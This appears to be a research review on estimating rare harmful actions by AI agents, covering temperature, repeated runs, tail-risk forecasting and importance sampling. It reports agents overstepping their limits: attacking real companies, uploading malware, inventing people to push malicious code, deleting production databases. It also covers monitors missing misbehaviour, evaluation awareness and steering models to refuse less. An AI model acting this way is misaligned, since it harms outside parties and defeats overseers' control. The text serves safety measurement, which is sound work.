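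Counting a request if even one of its 10,000 answers is judged harmful also magnifies the judge's mistakes. An automatic judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if every answer were harmless. The judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate on that model's answers must have been lower, but a rate of 2 in 100,000 would be enough to produce that figure. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are harder to explain this way, unless the judge made many more mistakes on those models' answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors. They also tested only single questions and answers, and only models that do not write out reasoning before answering.

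### The argument against deterministic testing

Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that greedy tests create an illusion of safety. If the greedy answer is safe, the test records no risk for the prompt, even if 1% of sampled answers would be harmful. Sampling 16 answers to that prompt would give a 15% chance of at least one harmful answer. The paper also argues that once an attacker finds a prompt with a harmful greedy answer, the prompt will keep working, because the system gives the same answer each time.

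The arithmetic behind the first objection is sound, but the paper's experiments add little support. One table reports how often attacks succeeded on seven models, with greedy decoding and with eight samples. The success rate rises from 6% to 32% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, and from 3% to 28% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. But the table's caption describes the pattern as one found "in our simulations", and the caption of an earlier table on reasoning refers to "simulated values", so these figures can't count as measurements of real models. The paper's claim that greedy tests miss more of the risk in more capable models depends on these figures.

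The comparison would also be biased against sampling with real data. Joshi and colleagues count a prompt as a failure under sampling if the greedy answer or any of the eight samples is harmful, so sampling can never come out safer than greedy decoding, even when the greedy answer is harmful and most samples are safe. One of their graphs also treats a single random sample as equivalent to a greedy answer, although a greedy answer's probability of harm can only be 0 or 1.

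Their first objection applies most clearly when developers test a system with greedy decoding and then release it with sampling. If the released system also decodes greedily, the test covers the answers users will get to the same prompts, apart from small variations caused by hardware. Developers still learn little from it about how the system responds to differently worded prompts. Joshi and colleagues accept that exactly repeatable outputs are essential for some purposes, such as checking that a software update has not broken anything and reconstructing past behaviour in an investigation.

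### Temperature and agents' actions

All these experiments tested answers to single prompts. Very few published studies vary the temperature and count an agent's harmful actions.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) studies simulated agents that must decide whether to take a particular action in a dilemma. In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for legal review. In the paper's temperature test, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6. At every temperature tested, a Mistral model broke them in 59% to 76% of runs, and three other models had violation rates near zero. Lowering the temperature would thus have greatly reduced DeepSeek V3.1's violations, but the Mistral model's would have remained common.

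The odds rule for a single choice can't fully account for the DeepSeek result. If breaking the rules were the less likely of two options, a higher temperature would bring its probability closer to one half but never above it. The text the model wrote before acting probably also varied and led to different decisions. Wording had an even larger effect than temperature. The main experiments all used a temperature of 0.7, yet rephrasing a scenario without changing its meaning shifted how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points.

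Other tests on agents measured ability or consistency, not harm. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a small experiment in which agents built on four models answered 20 questions five times each, at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points for any model, but the agents varied their actions more at 0.7 than at 0. The average number of different action sequences in five runs rose from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes that varied the temperature between 0.55 and 1.15 on cybersecurity tasks. The effect on success differed between models.

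A temperature setting doesn't always work as expected. In the experiment with 20 questions, Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. The service applied the temperature properly only after the experimenters also set top-p below 1.

### Choosing between sampling and greedy decoding

The best argument for greedy decoding in a deployed system is that it makes failures easier to find. If a prompt's greedy answer is harmful, one test reveals it, and the developer can fix the problem before release. Larsen found that a single greedy answer from Llama 3.1 8B received the same label as the majority of five answers on 98.7% of requests, compared with 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Larsen recommends temperature zero for safety-critical applications. Greedy decoding also makes it harder to obtain a harmful answer by repeating the same question,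 although an attacker can still reword it.

Greedy decoding can reduce or increase the total number of harmful actions, depending on how the risk is spread across requests. For example, an agent might handle 1,000 different requests once each, choosing between a harmful and a safe action each time. If the harm probability at a temperature of 1 is 0.01 for 990 of the requests and 0.7 for the other ten, sampling causes about 17 harmful actions on average ($990 \times 0.01 + 10 \times 0.7 = 16.9$), while greedy decoding causes ten because it always picks the more likely action. If the harm probability for the 990 safer requests is only 0.001, sampling causes about eight on average and greedy decoding still causes ten.

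Greedy decoding also concentrates the harm in this example on the same ten requests, so everyone who makes one of them is harmed. With sampling, 30% of the attempts at those requests would end safely. Greedy decoding also removes most of the benefit of drawing a second answer as a check, because the second answer will usually match the first.

Temperature affects the quality of ordinary work differently across models. In an engineering test, *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that the success rate of the small model ministral-3 fell from 54% at temperature zero to 42% at temperature 1, while two Gemma 4 models barely changed. By contrast, the coding agent DeepSWE-preview solved far fewer tasks at temperature zero than at its recommended setting.

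A developer can also combine the two methods. Howard and colleagues propose starting each answer with greedy decoding and checking whether its opening words match a known form of refusal. If they do, the system completes and returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature. With ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 2, between 14.5% and 38.2% of refused prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent non-refusal without the check. With it, the share fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. For prompts that the models did not refuse, the check typically made answers 2% to 4% slower. It offers no protection when the greedy answer is harmful.

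## How small probabilities add up across many runs

Lowering the temperature can make a rare harmful action rarer, but it seldom removes the risk. A popular agent may run millions of times, so an action that a tester would almost never see can be likely to happen at least once.

### The chance of at least one harmful run

If a run is harmful with probability $p$, it is harmless with probability $1-p$. Suppose that $N$ runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in any other. All of them are then harmless with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one harmful run is

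$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For small $p$, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$. If $Np$ is also well below 1, the chance of at least one harmful run, $1-(1-p)^N$, is close to $Np$, so doubling the number of runs roughly doubles the chance of harm. $Np$ is slightly too high because it counts a set of runs twice if two of them are harmful. When $Np$ is 0.1, for example, the true chance is about 0.095.

$Np$ is also the average number of harmful runs. That is exact for any $p$ and $N$, even if the runs are not independent. With a harm probability of one in a million, the figures are:

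| Runs | Average number of harmful runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a million runs produce one harmful run on average. The chance of at least one is 63%, made up of a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. To keep the chance of any harm in a million runs below 1%, a developer would need to reduce the probability of harm per run to about one in 100 million.

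### Steps within a long run

The same formula applies to the steps of a single run. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, a run of 2,000 actions has an 18% chance of including at least one harmful action. To keep the whole run's chance of harm to 1 in a million, the developer would have to reduce the risk of each action to about 1 in 2 billion.

That calculation treats every action as equally risky and independent of the others, which is rarely true of an agent. Listing the files in a folder does little damage, while deleting the folder may do a great deal. An exact formula is

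$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $h_t$ is the probability of harm at step $t$, given that no earlier step did harm. The values of $h_t$ can differ greatly from step to step.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a similar point about errors in long texts. They respond to a well-known argument that language models must fail at long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely correct only 37% of the time, and longer texts almost never are. Arbuzov and colleagues reply that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that errors on the others are much rarer. Their model is

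$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $n$ is now the number of tokens, $k$ the number of key tokens, and $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ the error rates for key tokens and the rest. Suppose that a text of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and that the other 950 have an error rate of 0.001%. The whole text is correct about 60% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token, the figure would be 0.004%.

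Errors also cluster in this account, because a language model that gets a key token wrong tends to produce later tokens that fit the mistake. The account combines other researchers' results, and nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark. It also covers correctness rather than harm, though an agent's risk may also depend on a few decisions.

An investigation that Anthropic published in September 2026 provides more direct evidence that an agent's earlier actions change its later risk. It covered four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models should have been working in a simulated network, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The investigators replayed parts of these runs by restoring the text up to a chosen point and sampling new continuations.

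One set of replays included a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 stopped its harmful activity in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context. When one more turn of its own activity followed the reminder, the model stopped in 55%, and after three more turns, in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The risk at a given step therefore depended heavily on what the model had just been doing.

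Dependence between steps can also change how likely a run that has already gone wrong is to stop. An internal research model at Anthropic attacked several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When investigators replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 68% chance of stopping within 200. If its decisions were strongly correlated, the chance could have stayed near 5.5% however long the run continued. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

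### Fleets with the same average

An average harm probability can hide large differences in how the risk is spread. In a uniform fleet of agents, every context has a harm probability of one in a million. In a concentrated fleet, one context in 10,000 has a harm probability of 0.01 and the rest have none. Both fleets average one in a million, because $0.0001 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$.

If a million runs each have a new context, the two fleets also have the same 63% chance of at least one harmful run. They differ when contexts recur. Suppose that each fleet serves 1,000 customers and that each customer's agent handles the same context 1,000 times:

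| | Uniform fleet | Concentrated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of harmful runs | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one harmful run | 63% | 9.5% |
| Average number of harmful runs when there is at least one | 1.6 | 10.5 |

The concentrated fleet will probably have no risky context among its 1,000 customers, and so no harmful runs. If one customer does have a risky context, that customer should expect about ten. After a harmful run in the concentrated fleet, the same context has a 63% chance of producing another within 100 runs, compared with 0.01% in the uniform fleet. However, the developer of the concentrated fleet can remove most of the danger by finding and fixing that one context, whereas the uniform fleet has no such context to fix.

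Training and testing for good average performance may do little to reduce a risk like this, because eliminating all the harm in either fleet would raise the share of harmless runs by only one in a million. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training on average performance can fail to control rare catastrophic behaviour, and that people searching for dangerous inputs may never find one.

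In practice, the risk can be uneven across runs. Anthropic initially scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found six runs that attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were attempts at the same test by the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, and all four attacked the same company.

### Faults that many copies share

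Copies of an agent usually have the same model, instructions and tools, so one fault can affect all of them at once. For example, a developer might run an agent 10,000 times a day. On one day in 1,000, a faulty update makes a tenth of the runs harmful, and on other days no run is harmful. The average probability of harm is then one in 10,000 per run. If each run independently had that probability of harm, about one run a day would be harmful, and there would almost never be more than ten in a day. With the shared fault, about 1,000 harmful runs happen on a single day. The expected total over 1,000 days is the same in both cases, but staff who could easily correct one mistake a day may be unable to deal with 1,000 at once.

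The four Opus 4.7 runs had a shared cause of this kind. The test asked the agent to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. A real company had a nearly identical name, and the configuration error let the agents reach its website, which each agent mistook for part of the exercise.

Runs can also influence one another directly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately allowed them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting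 harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took a harmful action in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44. The overall rate of 8% therefore doesn't describe any of the models well.

The 43 Mythos 5 runs were not independent draws. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. One agent also left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Nine runs went wrong and 34 did not, but sampling alone may not explain the difference, because the runs also differed in their prompts, in what earlier agents had left behind and in which of two simulated networks they used.

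### Severity and reversibility

Developers also need to know how much damage each kind of failure does. If failure $i$ has probability $p_i$ and costs $s_i$, failures cost an average of $\sum_i p_i s_i$ per run. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 runs and costs $10 to fix adds one cent per run, while one that happens once in a million runs and costs $10 million adds $10 per run.

Even the average cost can mislead when a single failure is large enough to ruin somebody. A company with a million dollars can't pay for a $10 million loss, however many successful runs came before it. Reversibility matters for a similar reason. If an agent deletes files that have a working backup, the owner loses some time, and the developer can correct the agent before the next run. Without a backup, the same deletion may destroy years of work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about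 reversible and irreversible threats when assessing whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

The severity of a harmful action often depends more on the surrounding system than on the agent. The same command might delete a test database at one company and the only copy of the customer records at another. Limiting the agent's access and keeping backups where it can't reach them therefore reduce the damage without changing how likely the model is to choose a harmful action.

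### Incidents and replays

A damaging run might be a rare result of random sampling, or it might be what the agent does nearly every time in that situation. A single incident doesn't show which, because the record can look the same in both cases. Investigators need to restore the context and the tools' responses and rerun the agent several times before they have good reason to blame sampling.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, which should have prevented any change to live systems. There is no public record of Lemkin or Replit recreating the situation and running the agent again, so nobody has established whether another run would also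 have deleted the database.

A similar deletion happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours. The damage was so great partly because Railway's system let one request delete the backups too. It was more reversible than it first appeared, since Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

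Landymore noted in the online magazine Futurism that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. Such an explanation is newly sampled text and can't show how often the agent would have repeated the deletion. There is no public record of a replay in this case either.

Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident. In the most aggressive of the four runs, the agent worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then found the real company's website, downloaded users' email addresses and other data, and deleted a user's account. In its written reasoning, the agent described the company as real but treated the attack as part of the exercise.

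When the investigators replayed key moments without changing anything, the model acted on the company's system in about 69% of replays. In 48% of replays it only read pages or data, and in the other 21% it tried to change data, bypass a login or scan the system. A different random draw could therefore have gone better, but some kind of intrusion was the usual result. Information about permission had a much larger effect than chance. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays with intrusions from 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition in the user's message cut it to zero.

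These replays began partway through the run, after the agent had spent hours looking for a solution. They show what the model tends to do from that point, but not how often a new run would reach it. Another model simulated any later tool results, and these may have been unrealistic.

The internal research model stopped in the original run but carried on in 94.5% of replays, so stopping was the unusual outcome. Because a single run can be unusual, sampling can make a dangerous agent look safe as well as cause a usually safe agent to do damage.

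### Rates that developers report

Developers publish some rates of unwanted behaviour in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. Some of these rates come from monitoring ordinary work, and others come from stress tests, which deliberately create situations in which a model is likely to misbehave.

The reported rates are low in ordinary use. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and found that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model) involved attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Anthropic describes the rate for Mythos 5 as comparable. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same upper limit for unwanted actions caught by monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card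 for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives upper limits of 0.01% for circumventing restrictions and 0.0002% for unauthorised data transfers.

A rate just below 0.01% would mean nearly 100 unwanted completions in every million. An agent may produce hundreds or thousands of completions in one run, and a run of 1,000 could contain up to 0.1 unwanted completions on average. If these occurred independently, nearly one run in ten might include at least one. If they came in bursts, far fewer runs would be affected, but each affected run would contain several.

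These figures include attempts that did no damage and leave out anything the monitoring missed, so they are not probabilities of harm. Anthropic ran newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the records of its three earliest-reported incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. In that run, the model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and 15 outside computers installed it. The model's reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated, which misled the monitors too.

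Stress tests give much higher rates. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated challenges that an agent could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In every case, the two newer models first wrote, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

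In the Mythos Preview system card's test of destructive actions, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time. But when testers supplied the opening part of a coding session, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%. A model's rate of destructive actions can therefore be low or high depending on how the test begins.

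For Opus 5, the stress-test rate of 30% is thousands of times as high as the limit reported for ordinary use. Both figures can be correct because the stress-test rate is a share of trials in a situation built to provoke harm, while the limit is for the share of single responses across everyday work, most of which offers little opportunity for harm. To predict harm in ordinary use from the stress test, a developer would also need to know how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

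OpenAI uses a method that falls between the two. Its deployment simulation repeats past tasks with a new model and simulates the tools' responses (AI Brief, 2026). In tests in realistic browsing and workplace environments, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. Earlier, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intentions in coding tasks more readily than GPT-5.5. Such comparisons can show progress between models, but a customer can't use them to work out how many harmful actions to expect in a million runs.

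Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, examining the model's internal workings suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A stress test could therefore overstate or understate what the model would do in an identical situation at work.

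## Estimating probabilities too small to observe

A few thousand test runs can't show that an agent's harm probability is below one in a million, because an agent ten or a hundred times as dangerous would probably also complete them without causing harm. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate very small probabilities from fewer runs, or from a model's internal workings.

### What a clean test proves

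As in deployment, $n$ independent test runs with harm probability $p$ are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest harm probability that a clean test leaves reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent does no harm in n independent test runs, the 95% upper bound on its probability of harm per run is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 harmless runs, the bound is about 0.3%. If the true probability were 0.3%, only about one in 20 sets of 1,000 runs would contain no harm. An agent with that probability would do harm about 3,000 times in a million runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million harmless runs.

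Measuring a small probability takes even more runs than putting a limit on it. With $n$ runs and a true probability $p$, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ of the true value, so an error of 10% requires about 100 harmful runs. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, that means about 100 billion runs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

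The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble the runs in deployment. Suppose a developer picks ten tasks at random and runs the agent 100 times on each. If all 1,000 runs are harmless, the developer knows a lot about those ten tasks but little about any others. Even if the agent did harm every time on 26% of all tasks, a random choice of ten would include none of those tasks about 5% of the time. The upper bound also rises if the judge misses harmful runs, doubling to $6/n$ if it detects only half of them.

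### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test that draws one answer per query can't distinguish a query that produces harm once in 10,000 draws from one that never does. Jones and colleagues instead measure the harm probability of every test query, then use the highest values to forecast how high the probabilities will go in a much larger set of queries. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw $m$ test queries, typically between 100 and 1,000, and measure the harm probability $p_i$ of each.
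2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, which rises as the probability rises.
3. Rank the scores. The highest of 1,000 stands for the top one in about 1,000 queries, the second highest for the top two in 1,000, and so on.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
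5. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The last step gives

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

where $Q_p(n)$ is the harm probability that only one query in $n$ should exceed.

For example, suppose the fitted line gives a harm probability of $10^{-6}$ for the top one in 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ for the top one in 1,000. Because of the double logarithm, every tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides the size of the exponent by the same number, here $6/4 = 1.5$:

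| Number of queries | Size of the exponent | Forecast of the highest harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful answers, but the forecast is that a million queries would include one that produces a harmful answer about 6.5% of the time.

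The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard forms as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that form is the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight at high scores. They support this choice by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, so the assumption is plausible but has to be tested.

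They forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest harm probability among the $n$ queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose harm probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example above, it is about one in 51,000 for a threshold of 1%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. The product formula for the steps of a run gives this chance when queries replace steps.

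These quantities can differ greatly. If each of 1,000 queries has a 0.001 probability of harm, the worst-query risk is 0.001 and no query exceeds a threshold of 0.5, but the aggregate risk is 0.63.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues forecast the results of large sets of these queries from small ones and compared the forecasts with the actual values. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. The average errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

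| Quantity | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

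Most of these experiments saved computing time by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the fixed sentence's probability understates the chance of a harmful answer. The key word's probability is higher because Jones and colleagues calculated it as if the model had already written the words before it. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, the probabilities in this test were much higher, so errors of many orders of magnitude were less likely.

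They also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.06 orders of magnitude, rising to 0.19 for questions where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned choice the more likely one. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

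### When deployment brings different queries

The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers change their queries in response to what works, or when ordinary users find new uses for a model.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated harm probability rose from about one in a million to 19% in the most harmful rewording. Using the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But the split was random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both groups, which makes this an easier test than predicting the risk of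 new requests.

Forecasts can also fail when both sets come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts labelled as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

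One explanation is that a small test set can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an especially risky kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million would contain about 100. The ten highest test scores would then come only from common queries, and no line through them could predict the risk of the rare ones. The true curve may also bend upwards beyond the range of the test.

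Chance is another source of error, and it usually pushes forecasts in the opposite direction. The method assumes that about one query in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but the true share can be larger or smaller. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, with ten points, these errors make forecasts too high on average. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that about two thirds of their forecasts were overestimates. Developers can't rely on this tendency as a safety margin, though, because the error from a missing kind of query can easily outweigh it.

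### Importance sampling

Forecasting needs a harm probability for each query, and measuring one of around $10^{-4}$ by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. Importance sampling reduces this number by making harmful answers more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues draw $k$ answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, which they call the proposal model. Their estimate of the original model's harm probability is

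$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i;c)$$

where $c$ is the query, $x_i$ is the $i$-th answer, $p$ is its probability under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the altered model, and $h$ is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the altered model gives it with probability 0.2. Each appearance of that answer then has a weight of $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$. In 500 draws from the altered model, the answer should appear about 100 times, which gives the correct estimate of $100 \times 0.0005/500 = 0.0001$. In 500 draws from the original model, that answer would have a 95% chance of never appearing.

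The estimate is correct on average for any altered model that can produce every harmful answer the original can. However, a single estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model makes some harmful answers common but leaves others rare. Suppose the original model gives each of two harmful answers with probability 0.00005, while the altered model gives one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.00001. In 99.5% of tests with 500 draws, the rarer answer never appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. These errors average out over many tests, but a developer who runs only one will probably get a figure that is too low, with no sign that anything is wrong.

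Angell and colleagues build the altered model by adjusting the original's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, so that it refuses less often. A strong adjustment produces more harmful answers, but also answers the original model would hardly ever give. The researchers therefore keep the altered model close to the original, either by blending the two models' probabilities for each token or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. An automatic search chooses the combination of settings.

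On 313 harmful requests, the method's estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. It also worked on innocent questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. The reduction in samples was largest where such answers were rarest.

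These checks could cover only probabilities that ordinary sampling can measure. With 10,000 samples, the smallest estimate above zero is $10^{-4}$, and the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harm. Some of the published estimates are far smaller. For one request, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. An estimate of zero means only that the altered model produced no harmful answers in that sample, and one of the rewordings raised Qwen's estimate to 14%.

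The calculation requires the probability of each answer under both models, and adjusting the activations requires the original model's weights. The company that trained a model has both, but a customer who can only send it text does not.

### Reaching rarer events

Yang and colleagues train the altered model instead of adjusting its activations. Their method repeatedly changes the model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It can start without any examples of the event because it uses a related signal that can improve before the event ever happens. If the event were an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command.

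They tested the method mainly on events whose probability they could calculate precisely, such as the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a short output. For probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. The two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the outputs were at most 50 tokens long. The probability of a token is also an unusually good training signal for the appearance of that token, and a developer might not find one as good for a complicated kind of harm.

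*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of building an altered one. The method starts many answers at once, pauses them at regular points, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies answers in the small groups that seem more likely to end in harm and drops some from the crowded groups, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total stays the same.

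Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two look dangerous. The software replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It keeps 50 of the other 98 answers, which share the remaining 0.98. All 100 then continue separately. If five of the dangerous copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated harm probability is $5 \times 0.0004 = 0.002$. The estimate is correct on average however the software sorts the answers, but good sorting makes it much more precise. Liu and colleagues sort them by the model's activations, which can indicate early whether an answer will be unsafe.

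A related technique divides a rare event into levels of increasing severity. If one answer in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six levels, the probability of reaching the last is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. Each of the one-in-ten probabilities is large enough to measure separately. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models whose internal workings the tester cannot see.

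### Estimates from a model's internals

All the sampling methods above need to produce the harmful behaviour at least occasionally. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to estimate the probability of behaviour that nobody has been able to produce. In its main example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 separate measurements are all too high. If a different feature inside the model causes each high measurement, and each feature is independently active one time in 100, the probability of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. No search would find such a case, but a researcher could calculate its probability from the 20 features.

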